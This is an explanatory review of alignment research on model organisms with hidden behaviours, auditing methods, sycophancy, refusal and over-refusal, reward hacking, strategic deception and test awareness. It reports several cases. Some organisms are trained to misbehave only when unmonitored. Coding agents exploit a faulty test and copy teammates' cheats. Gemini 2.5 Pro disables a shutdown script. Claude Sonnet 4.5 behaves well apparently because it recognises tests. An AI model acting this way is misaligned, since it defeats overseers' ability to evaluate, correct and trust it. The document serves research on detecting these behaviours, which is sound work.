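Some organisms in these experiments may have been hard to read only because they showed their behaviour less often, which gave an investigator less to find. Szablewski and colleagues therefore trained the same behaviour in several ways and adjusted the training until the behaviour was about equally strong in each case.

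The study used two small models, OLMo 2 1B and Gemma 3 1B, to make 61 model organisms, which are models trained to show a chosen behaviour. Each organism had one of three harmless behaviours: giving false facts about baking cakes, preferring Italian food, or bringing up submarines in any discussion of the military. Of the seven kinds of training, three used transcripts, synthetic documents or *preference pairs*, which are two answers to the same prompt, one marked as better. Three more used the same kinds of data mixed with an equal amount of unrelated text.

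The seventh was meant to be more realistic. OLMo's developers have published their training data, so Szablewski and colleagues could repeat the stage at which the model learns from preference pairs. They altered or added pairs so that the preferred answer showed the behaviour, but these made up less than 2.5% of the roughly 378,000 pairs. The model thus learned the behaviour along with everything else that stage normally teaches, which the researchers call integrated training.

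They measured strength as a simple proportion:

expression rate = answers that show the behaviour / all answers to prompts on the relevant topic

They changed the amount of training data and the learning rate, which controls how far each example moves the model, until the other organisms' rates were close to that of the integrated one. These are the rates for OLMo on 435 test prompts:

| Behaviour | Original model | Organisms |
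| --- | --- | --- |
| False baking facts | 3.2% | 23.4% to 30.6% |
| Italian food | 3.0% | 9.2% to 14.5% |
| Submarines | 20.7% | 74.9% to 80.5% |

The matching is good but not exact. The highest rate for Italian food is still more than one and a half times the lowest.

An organism could also be identified if it showed the behaviour in answers to unrelated prompts, so the researchers checked such answers and found the behaviour in only 0.14% of them on average. They also asked an AI investigator to guess the behaviour from ordinary answers alone. The investigator did fairly well on the OLMo submarine models trained on documents, so the researchers left all the document-trained submarine models out of the main comparison.

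### What the four methods found

Szablewski and colleagues compared four methods:

- An *activation oracle* is a language model trained to describe another model's activations in words.
- *Steering* adds the average difference between the organism and its original model to the organism's activations, and an investigator looks for changes in what it writes.
- The *logit lens* translates this difference directly into words that it makes more probable.
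- The *Jacobian lens* does the same, but corrects for the way activations change from layer to layer.

The first two are stricter tests because an AI investigator has to guess the behaviour, whereas for the two lenses, a judge that already knows the behaviour decides which words are relevant.

Scores varied widely between organisms with the same behaviour, and the kind of training that made one behaviour easiest to read often did not do so for another. Integrated training was the main exception, giving the lowest or second-lowest score in essentially every comparison that used oracles or steering. This did not always hold with the logit lens, where Italian food was a counterexample.

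The researchers also made 96 organisms by *distillation*, in which one model learns from the answers of another, its teacher. For instance, they would train a fresh Gemma model on transcripts of an OLMo organism answering many prompts. Most of the teachers were trained organisms, and the rest were ordinary models with instructions in the prompt. The researchers also matched the strength of the behaviour in these organisms. The table gives the oracles' average accuracy.

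| Organisms | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| All organisms trained directly | 41.1% |
| Integrated training only | 10.8% |
| All students of trained organisms | 16.3% |
| Students of transcript-trained organisms | 28.9% |
| Students of document-trained organisms | 21.7% |
| Students of preference-trained organisms | 5.6% |

Szablewski and colleagues suggest that ordinary fine-tuning data has an unnatural style that a method can detect. A student model, by contrast, learns only from its teacher's answers, most of which are in the teacher's usual style.

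The reason for the low scores after integrated training is less certain. According to Minder and colleagues, a model gains nothing from a constant bias towards submarines if only about one example in 40 mentions them. If dilution were the whole explanation, though, mixing in an equal amount of unrelated text should lower scores at least a little, but it did not do so reliably. Of eight comparisons using oracles on OLMo, accuracy fell substantially in two, rose substantially in two and stayed about the same in four.

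This seems to conflict with the earlier finding that mixing reduces the traces. Part of the difference may arise because Szablewski and colleagues adjusted the training to keep the behaviour equally strong, whereas Minder and colleagues' mixed models had also learned the false facts less firmly. Besides dilution, integrated training started from an earlier version of the model and usually used a lower learning rate. The experiment shows that the whole procedure often produces less readable models, but not which part is responsible.

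The organisms became harder to read when the researchers generated new training data about submarines but kept the training methods and the strength the same. Changing the order of the training data made little difference, although they tested this only on the baking facts. Sparse autoencoders did so poorly that the researchers left them out of the main results. On unrelated prompts, only one of twelve Gemma organisms scored above the level expected from noise.

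All the main results also depend on having the original model for comparison. Without it, the methods generally did worse. Someone auditing a finished commercial model may not have the original. Even a developer who has kept earlier versions would be comparing models that differ in many ways besides the one fault.

The integrated organisms are the closest of these to a model that picks up a fault in normal training, but they are small models, and researchers deliberately put a harmless behaviour into their data at only one stage. The low scores on these organisms are a good reason to doubt that success on ordinary organisms will carry over. They don't show that real deception would be equally hard to read. Planning to deceive might need more elaborate internal processing than a preference for pasta, which could make it easier or harder to detect.

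### Side damage and leaked text

An organism may also differ from a normal model in ways unrelated to its hidden behaviour. Arcadia Alignment compared several published organisms with the models they came from, including some from AuditBench and some with emergent misalignment. Most did almost as well as the original models on a standard general-knowledge test. But they tended to follow instructions less reliably and predict web text less well, and nearly all had less consistent preferences.

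A narrower check, such as whether answers are coherent, can miss this damage. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* reports that its improved models give coherent answers 99% of the time, compared with 67% for earlier ones. But Arcadia Alignment found less consistent preferences in emergently misaligned models at every size it tested.

The clearest fault was leaked training text. Arcadia Alignment collected 18,584 completions from document-trained AuditBench organisms built on the 14-billion-parameter Qwen 3. It did not tell the models to play PRISM-4, yet 15.2% of the completions mentioned PRISM-4 or its fictional developer. In a sample of 300 such leaks, 41% were unrelated to the prompt, which would be about 6% of all completions. About half of these unrelated leaks also described the hidden behaviour. For example, when asked what had inspired a book's author, the flattery model cited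 PRISM-4's habit of praising people.

Arcadia Alignment also found that one Qwen organism used its reasoning format correctly only 56% of the time, down from 100%. One of AuditBench's authors replied in the comments that they had trained the Qwen models without reasoning and in a new format, which probably explained the problem. AuditBench's main results came from the Llama models. The reply is a good explanation of the reasoning problem, but it does not explain the leaks.

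Another commenter thought most of the evidence of damage was weak. The commenter argued that predicting web text is a poor test of a chat model, and that a model trained to speak in verse can be expected to follow some instructions badly. On this view, the models still work, but their behaviours are too conspicuous for a test of auditing. That seems a fair reading of the benchmark scores. The leaks are more serious, because a method can find the secret in them without detecting the behaviour itself.

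A small team of independent researchers uses leakage to uncover an organism's trained behaviour. One of them explained in the same comments that they have the organism complete many short openings, then rank the completions by how much more probable they are under the organism than under a trusted reference model. Suppose a passage about PRISM-4 has a perplexity of 40 under the reference model and 5 under the organism, while one about the weather has 12 and 11. The PRISM-4 passage would rank near the top. For many public organisms, completions that revealed the behaviour were among the top 10 or 100, and some were word-for-word training text.

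The team reports that an agent with this tool identifies the behaviour in 73% of cases on AuditBench, more than with any other tool tested, and in nearly all cases when the organism learned from documents. They regard this as a warning about the organisms, because a model that became deceptive in normal training would have no documents describing its deception to leak. A tool that relies on leaks could therefore perform far better in tests than in use.

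Model organisms can also contain plain mistakes. Sheshadri and colleagues found that in about a fifth of their conversations, the model had continued past its answer and invented the user's next message. Almost all the models that did this had received the stricter secrecy training. A bug in the training data caused the problem. On average, 11.2% of the training pairs had a user's message in place of the assistant's answer. The researchers corrected the data, retrained the models and repeated their experiments.

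In the worst-affected model, the share of answers with invented messages fell from 66.3% to 0.6%. Three of the retrained models kept 95.4% of the original's performance on instruction-following tests, which suggests that the Llama organisms suffered only mild damage of this kind. They still went off topic at times and invented facts about PRISM-4.

### A verdict from the builders

One team set out to build a varied collection of models that hide their intentions, and used it to test whether methods that look inside a model can detect this. They mostly used Llama 3.3 70B. In one case they trained it to agree with users' mistaken beliefs when a tag on the message indicated that nobody was monitoring it, and to correct them when the tag indicated monitoring. For each model they calculated a misalignment gap:

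rate of misbehaviour when unmonitored − rate of misbehaviour when monitored

A large gap suggests that the model behaves well because of the monitoring. The gaps were large in some situations and small in others, so the builders were not sure how much, if anything, their models were hiding. They tried two detection methods on eight combinations of model and situation. The methods worked well on some and did little better than chance on others.

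The project's leader concluded that the organisms were too simple for the results to apply to current leading models, let alone more powerful ones. An explicit tag is a much easier clue than anything a deployed model would have to rely on. But the leader came away more hopeful about the approach, and expected that a method that worked on hundreds of very different organisms would be more likely to work on a kind of deception nobody had built.

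## Which lessons carry over to choosing behaviours for alignment research?

Researchers can also study unwanted behaviours that ordinary models already show, such as refusing harmless requests, agreeing with users who are wrong and cheating on programming tests. This avoids the artifacts of deliberate training, but researchers can still repeat the mistakes they made with subject-verb agreement. The grammar experiments suggest six criteria for choosing a behaviour, which matter most when many people are about to build on the same behaviour.

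### Six criteria

| Criterion | Case from the grammar experiments |
| --- | --- |
| A simpler explanation predicts a different output | Matching the verb to the nearest noun gives the wrong form after an attractor |
| The label does not depend on what the model says about itself | The subject's number fixes the right verb, while models' answers to questions about grammar often differ from their own probabilities |
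| The inputs differ in one thing only | Replacing "author" with "authors" leaves every other word in place |
| A system that cannot have the property fails the test | A model that only counted short word sequences passed most of a priming test for syntax, which exposed the test as too easy |
| Researchers test several related behaviours | Success on agreement did not predict success on negative polarity items |
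| Researchers say how far they expect the result to extend | The 2016 verdict on language modelling in general rested on very few networks |

A researcher can add a baseline, test a second behaviour or narrow a claim after the first results are in. Labels are harder to fix later. Without a reliable way to tell which outputs show the behaviour, there is nothing to check a method against. Four behaviours that alignment researchers often study differ most in this respect:

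| Behaviour | What decides the label | A simpler explanation to rule out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sycophancy | The correct answer to a factual question | The model copies words from the prompt |
| Refusal | The reply itself, plus a human judgement of whether the request was harmful | The model reacts to words such as "kill" |
| Reward hacking | Whether the work breaks a stated rule in order to pass a check | The model copies any solution that works |
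| Strategic deception | The model's beliefs and aims, which nobody can observe directly | The model has learned a reflex or is playing a role |

### Sycophancy: is the model copying the user?

*Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter a user at the expense of accuracy. The basic test is to ask the model the same question with and without the user's opinion. Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) did this in *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, using four-choice questions on science, medicine and engineering and three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. In one of their examples, the right answer is (D), helium. When the user adds "I believe the answer is (B)", which is hydrogen, the model switches to B. Researchers can tell from the answer key that the switch is a mistake, without asking the model why it switched.

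A model that repeated whatever letter the user had just written would also switch to B, so Chen and colleagues replaced the stated letter with a description that shared no content words with the answer. For hydrogen, the description was "the lightest and most abundant element, forming the bulk of stars". Another language model wrote the descriptions, and a program checked them for overlapping words. If the model were only copying, it should now stay with D.

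The models still switched answers on some questions. Chen and colleagues analysed only those questions, so their result shows that a model can defer to an opinion without copying it, but not how often this happens.

They then used activation patching to look for the attention heads that carry the opinion, copying each head's output from the plain prompt into the run with the opinion. But a head could bring the model back towards D just because it helps to produce any answer. To tell these two roles apart, the researchers made a third version with no opinion, in which they swapped the letters of helium and hydrogen. The right answer is now B, so a model that follows the content also changes from D to B. Heads that matter in both comparisons retrieve answers, while those that matter only when the user has given an opinion probably carry that opinion.

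In Llama 3.1 8B, the opinion reached the end of the prompt around layer 12, and the model began retrieving its answer at layer 17. Disabling a few of the early heads removed most of the sycophantic switches but hardly affected accuracy on plain questions. In the other two models, the opinion was spread over more heads. When Chen and colleagues repeated the search with descriptions in place of letters, eight of the ten most important early heads were the same.

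### Is it the user that matters?

These controls don't rule out another explanation, that the model gives weight to any claim in its prompt, whoever makes it. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) tested this on four commercial models from OpenAI and Anthropic in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* Their experiments and the description test together distinguish three explanations. The table shows whether each one alone predicts a switch to the wrong answer.

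| Version of the prompt | Copying words | Pleasing the user | Trusting claims in general |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The user names the wrong answer | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The user describes it in other words | No | Yes | Yes |
| Someone else names it | Yes | No | Yes |
| The user names it, but only a private grader will see the reply | Yes | No | Yes |

The models also switched answers when someone other than the user made the claim. They followed an unsupported claim from the user more often than one from a neutral third party, but they followed experts, reference works and search tools far more often than the user. When the user and a more reliable source supported different wrong answers, models that changed their answer mostly switched to the source's answer.

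Hiding the reply from the user made little difference. A researcher can measure this with the same kind of subtraction as the licensing interaction for filler-gap dependencies. Suppose a model gives the wrong answer 60% of the time with the user's claim and 10% without it when the user will see the reply, and 57% and 9% when only a grader will. The effect of the audience is

(60 − 10) − (57 − 9) = 2 percentage points

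These numbers are invented, but Shapira and colleagues did find a small difference. If the claim's effect had come mainly from sycophancy, most of it should have disappeared in private.

*Sycophancy* may therefore be a misleading name for this behaviour, at least on factual questions. The user still influenced the model more than a neutral third party did. *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) reported that a user's opinion triggers the switch regardless of the expertise the user claims. That may be compatible with the newer results, because claiming expertise is weaker evidence than a record of being right.

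A model that never changed its answer would score perfectly on a test of sycophancy. Shapira and colleagues therefore also tested questions the models had first got wrong, with someone suggesting the right answer. When half the suggestions were right and half were wrong, Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's answer 21% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 78% of the time. But Opus 5 also followed a reliable source much less often, at 27% against 98%. Telling models in the prompt to be less sycophantic made them follow both users and reliable sources less often.

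They found a similar connection inside two smaller open models. They used examples of sycophancy to choose 1,000 weights and set those weights to zero. The models became less sycophantic and kept most of their general abilities, but they also accepted fewer corrections from reliable sources. An intervention that reduces sycophancy may therefore act on something more general and mostly useful.

*Pander Score* (2026) tries not to count reasonable changes of mind as sycophancy. A patient who believes a doctor's diagnosis, for example, is not being sycophantic. The researchers chose questions on which a user is unlikely to know anything the model does not, and removed prompts that contained new evidence.

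### Wording, and different kinds of sycophancy

Prompts can differ in more ways than researchers intended. SycEval, a benchmark that scripts the user's objection, reported that models give in more often when the objection comes before their answer than when it comes after. Gupta, Jindal and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, noticed that in the two mildest forms of objection, the early version names an answer while the late one only asks whether the model is sure. They added a late objection that names an answer. The table shows how each change affected the share of replies that matched the user's answer, in percentage points.

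| Model and task | Naming an answer | Objecting early |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-3B, multiple choice | +45.7 | −14.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, multiple choice | +48.9 | −33.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, multiple choice | +14.1 | +20.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, free answers | +26.8 | −14.4 |
| Qwen3-4B, free answers | +15.1 | +5.7 (not significant) |

When naming was held constant, an early objection made models give in less often in three of the five cases, the opposite of what SycEval had reported. SycEval tested commercial models, so these figures do not show how much of its result came from naming.

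Gupta and colleagues also varied where the formatting instruction appeared. When it was in the question instead of the objection, Qwen2.5-3B gave in 19.0 points more often and Qwen3-4B 7.8 points less often on the same 36 questions. The two instructions were worded slightly differently, so position may not be the only cause. Still, a benchmark that used only one version could rank the models differently from one that used the other.

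The researchers sampled 20 replies to each question because a model that gives in 20% of the time would appear never to give in if they looked only at its most likely reply.

Sycophancy also comes in several kinds. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn, 2026) distinguishes factual sycophancy, in which a model accepts a false claim after first correcting it, from opinion sycophancy, in which it endorses a user's view after first staying neutral. The researchers trained a probe to detect one kind and tested it on the other. They scored the probe by how often it ranked a sycophantic reply above a non-sycophantic one, so 0.5 is chance. In Gemma 3 12B, a probe trained on factual sycophancy scored 0.91 on opinion sycophancy, compared with 0.93 for a probe trained on opinion sycophancy. In Llama 3.1 8B, the two scores were 0.61 and 0.92.

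Someone who had studied only Gemma might have concluded that models represent sycophancy in one way. Baez and colleagues acknowledge that the two sets of conversations may differ in other ways, but both models received the same prompts, so those differences are less likely to explain the contrast between the models.

The form of pressure matters too. Chen and colleagues found that when the user only asked "Are you sure?", just four of the ten most important early heads were the same as when the user proposed an answer. Some of the others seemed to suppress the model's original answer. Shapira and colleagues found no consistent sign that their 1,000 weights also support excessive praise or excessive agreement with a user's moral views. Researchers reporting a result about sycophancy should therefore specify the kind of sycophancy, the form of pressure and the models.

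### Refusal

Refusals are easy to recognise, and researchers have studied them intensively. *Minionese* (2026) summarises the results. In 2024 Arditi and colleagues found a single direction in models' activations that controls refusal. Removing it stops a model from refusing harmful requests, and adding it makes the model refuse harmless ones. In 2025 Wollschläger and colleagues found that many different directions can control refusal. The same year, Zhao and colleagues separated a direction for refusing from one for recognising harm. A model can apparently still register a request as harmful after a user has tricked it into answering.

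The usual way of finding the refusal direction compares prompts that differ in much more than harmfulness. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026), for instance, follows Arditi and colleagues' method with 450 harmful prompts from one collection and 450 harmless ones from another. The two collections differ in subject and style, so the direction between their average activations may also reflect those differences. Closer pairs are easy to write. "How can I kill the weeds in my garden?" and "How can I kill the fish in my neighbour's pond?" share the word "kill", but only the second asks for help with something harmful.

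Such pairs would also test a simple rival explanation, that the model refuses whenever it sees a word like "kill". *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) shows that models can learn something close to this rule. The researchers trained models on 256 harmful requests with answers that explained what was wrong with the request. In each version of the training data, they chose one of five words ("drug", "kill", "money", "steal" or "shoot") and added an explicit refusal to the roughly 51 answers whose requests contained it. The trained models then complied less often with harmless questions containing that word, while their answers to other questions hardly changed. Although this does not show that commercial models refuse for such shallow reasons, it suggests a simple baseline, a filter that only looks for keywords. If the filter sorts the test prompts as well as the model does, the prompts cannot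 show that the model recognises harm.

A model may also use different mechanisms to refuse harmful and harmless requests. In *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026), removing the general refusal direction lowered refusals of harmful requests from 68% to 20%. But when the model wrongly refused a harmless request, its activations resembled those for requests it answers. A researcher who wants to reduce unnecessary refusals should therefore study those refusals directly.

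### Reward hacking among agents

*Reward hacking* means earning a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. It can have much clearer labels than most alignment problems. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave AI agents programming problems in which one test wrongly rejected correct code. An agent could pass that test only by writing code that the instructions forbade. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the faulty test.

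Vaid ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Working alone, agents based on gpt-5.6-luna cheated 7% of the time. In teams that shared a record of everyone's work, 33% cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. Most of the difference came from an extra sentence in the team instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests is accepted. When Vaid gave that sentence to agents working alone, 30 of 68 cheated, and when Vaid removed it from the team instructions, 4 of 68 did.

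Cheating then spread through the record. 94% of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat also cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. The effect varied between models. The table shows the percentage of agents that cheated, by the number of accepted cheats in the record.

| Model | None | One | Three |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44 | 96 | 100 |
| gpt-4.1 | 9 | 86 | 94 |
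| gpt-5.6-terra | 17 | 58 | 68 |

Agents seem to copy accepted cheats partly because acceptance works as permission and partly because the cheat shows them code that passes the test. Vaid separated these explanations by keeping the cheat the same and changing how the record described it. Adding a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance lowered copying from 96% to 68%, so permission matters, but copying remained common. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected nearly every cheat, yet 59 of the 172 agents that saw one still cheated. When agents working alone saw the method as a piece of code with no author, cheating rose from 4 of 60 to 12 of 60.

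The agents often wrote that they were copying the cheat because earlier work of this kind had passed. Vaid gives more weight to the experiments with labels, because a model's written reasoning can leave out the real causes of its behaviour. Hu and Levy's comparison of questions with probabilities supports the same caution.

The habit of cheating did not carry over far. On a new problem in the same conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty record. Among fresh agents that took over with only the first agent's notes, 39% cheated. In networks of 256 agents, where cheating had spread from neighbour to neighbour, none of 3,055 agents cheated on the second problem.

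The differences between models may not generalise far either. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. Yet Vaid cites a study by Hu and colleagues in which an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7, copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5. Vaid also acknowledges that most of the experiments began with a planted cheat, and that every task was a programming problem with one faulty test.

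### Strategic deception

Strategic deception probably matters most for safety, and it meets the criteria least well. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, define it as systematically trying to cause a false belief in someone else to bring about some outcome. A false statement is therefore not enough to establish deception, because whoever assigns the label also has to know what the model believes and what it is trying to achieve. Other researchers draw the boundary differently, and some study lying, which they define as saying something the model believes to be false, whether or not it plans to mislead anyone. For subject-verb agreement, by contrast, a dictionary and a parse of the sentence are enough to label nearly every case.

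Smith and colleagues describe three ways in which a label can go wrong.

An opossum that plays dead misleads predators by reflex, whereas a poker player bluffs because of what an opponent will think. A model that researchers have trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice is probably more like the opossum. To tell a reflex from a bluff, an experimenter has to change what the other party seems to believe and see whether the behaviour changes.

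In one test, the prompt has the model role-play a secret service agent who knows of a security breach, and the president asks whether the documents are safe. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured him that they were, but it surrounded the lie with stage directions about its posture and steady voice, so it may have been writing fiction. In another test, a user says that a correct answer will help to build a biological weapon and asks for a single letter. Gemma 3 27B often gave a wrong letter and then explained that it had done so on purpose, so its answer was unlikely to deceive the user.

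Smith and colleagues told Gemini in a prompt that it was Qwen, another company's model, and it kept saying so under ordinary questioning. If the prompt changed what Gemini believed about itself, its false statement was sincere.

Researchers often avoid the question of intent by asking only whether a model contradicts its own beliefs. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) describes one collection of tests that does this. One of its models has learned the user's gender and keeps it secret. If the model denies knowing the gender but shows in other conversations that it does, the researchers count the denial as a lie. This is an improvement, but it assumes the model believes the same thing across these conversations.

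In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) of the UK's AI Security Institute checked that assumption by surveying seven families of trained model organisms. They found little evidence that most of them believed the opposite of what they said. They then trained 13 of their own, which mention the hidden belief in their written reasoning and deny it in their replies. They also tested whether the belief affects other tasks. For example, a model that thinks the user is a woman should choose feminine forms when it translates the user's diary into French, even though nobody has asked about gender. Their newer models drew on the belief in 78% of such tasks.

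They tried several lie detectors on these models. The table gives the median *balanced accuracy*, which is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest replies passed. Chance performance is 0.5.

| Detector | Models told to lie | Models trained to lie |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Probe trained on true and false statements | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Probe on the answer to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |
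| Classifier using answers to unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

A fourth detector, a language model that reads the written reasoning, scored 0.82 on the trained models. This detector had an advantage because the researchers had kept only conversations in which the reasoning revealed the belief. Cooney and colleagues see a circularity that is hard to escape, since researchers can prove that a model is lying only if they can already detect the lie in some setting. The lies that are hardest to detect are therefore left out of the test.

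*From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026) lists some indirect approaches, such as changing how much a model could gain by deceiving and checking whether its actions match its stated intentions. Such experiments can rule out explanations even when they cannot establish a belief. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, describes how Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that was going to shut it down. Its written reasoning suggested that it was confused, because it could not both finish its task and allow the shutdown. When the researchers added to the prompt that the shutdown took priority, the model always complied, so it was probably not resisting shutdown.

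### Rare cases, and models that recognise a test

Only about 5% of the sentences in the 2016 agreement study contained an attractor, but that still left tens of thousands of hard examples. Researchers have no comparable supply of examples of serious misalignment. Cooney and colleagues write that the field lacks examples of highly capable misaligned models, and Smith and colleagues think it quite possible that current models never deceive strategically in natural settings.

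Rarity also means that most of a detector's flags can be wrong even when its error rates are low. Suppose a detector catches 90% of deceptive conversations and wrongly flags 1% of honest ones, and one conversation in 10,000 is deceptive. In a million conversations, it would catch 90 of the 100 deceptive ones and wrongly flag 9,999 honest ones. Fewer than one flag in a hundred would be correct, although the detector would look excellent on a test with equal numbers of deceptive and honest conversations. Agreement researchers never had this problem, because they only wanted to know how often a model was right on each kind of sentence.

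A more basic difference is that in alignment research, a model may behave well because it recognises a test. Researchers who compare the probabilities of "is" and "are" have little reason to worry about this. Surrounding text can shift a model's grammatical preferences, but there is no evident reason for a model to conceal what it has learned about verbs.

Smith and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to guess the job of the person most likely to have written various prompts. For prompts from a widely used honesty test, it often guessed an AI safety researcher or an AI engineer. It rarely did so for a control set of prompts from real applications, which rules out the possibility that it gave the same guess for every prompt. The result does not prove that the model makes such guesses when nobody asks it to.

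The effect can be large. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved in 0% of Anthropic's existing alignment tests, an unexpected improvement. The model had become better at recognising the tests. When a team led by Jack Lindsey found a direction in the activations associated with this recognition and subtracted it, the rate of misbehaviour rose to about 8%.

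The intervention only partly removed the model's awareness of being tested, and changing activations can have other effects, so the 8% does not measure what the model would do in ordinary use. But it does show that researchers could not simply accept the 0%. For any behaviour that developers disapprove of, researchers need some evidence that the model behaves the same way when it sees no sign of a test, which studies of grammar never required.

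### The dispute over proxy tasks

Much of this research uses a convenient task in place of the problem that worries people. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) argues that researchers should do this more deliberately. The DeepMind team had given up on fully reverse-engineering networks and now recommends *proxy tasks*, which researchers can score on today's models and which stand in for a goal they cannot yet test. A proxy is good if success on it would convince you that you had moved closer to the goal. One of the team's examples is finding the hidden objective of a trained model organism.

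Their argument draws on their own work on sparse autoencoders, which they studied for much of 2024. They judged progress largely by how accurately a few features could reproduce a model's activations. The scores improved, but the team could not say what a better score was good for. They learned more from practical tests. For example, they had expected classifiers built on a few features to work better on unfamiliar data, but this was mostly false. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) also pointed to the Sonnet 4.5 case, where simply adding or subtracting a direction worked better than more complex methods.

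The team are wary of very small models, GPT-2 small and model organisms built to order, because it is too easy to study quirks that will not generalise. They do not rule such projects out, but they want a more convincing link to a real goal. It would be hard to show such a link for most circuit studies of agreement.

The obvious danger is that people improve the score and lose sight of the goal. The team give the example of a lie detector that catches only models that write "I should lie now". *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a review that otherwise supports the approach, considers this the approach's main risk. With sycophancy, for example, a developer who looked only at deference to users would prefer Opus 5 to Sonnet 5, and would not notice that Opus 5 also ignores most suggestions from reliable sources. Subject-verb agreement carried less of this risk because developers had little reason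 to train models to pass the tests.

Yogesh, in *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, rejects the compromise and argues that researchers should commit either to understanding the machine or to improving the metric. A commenter on the DeepMind post defends curiosity by arguing that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would be used, and might never have produced them if they had considered only plans likely to produce results within ten years. Others reply that most progress comes from small steps.

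The DeepMind team partly accept this objection. They think some researchers should follow their curiosity, though they disagree among themselves about how many. But they expect too many to do so anyway, because researchers enjoy it, and they suggest checking after about two weeks whether an exploratory project is making progress. Lindsey's team, whose work the DeepMind team admire, explore more freely and use objective tasks mainly to check their findings.

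The grammar experiments offer some support to both sides. Linzen and colleagues had no practical application in mind, and a two-week limit might have ended the work before anyone understood why the first language model failed. But agreement was itself a proxy for the ability to track sentence structure, and how well a model handled it turned out to be a poor guide to how well it handled negative polarity items.

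The DeepMind team also argue that work on models far from future systems is useful mostly for testing methods, and less for its findings about those models. This applies to much of the agreement research, provided the tests are varied enough. Kumon and Yanaka used several words as fillers and as possible continuations, so that a method could not succeed by learning a single word. The DAS results still changed considerably on sentences with an entirely different vocabulary, so methods should also be tested on a separate set of sentences.
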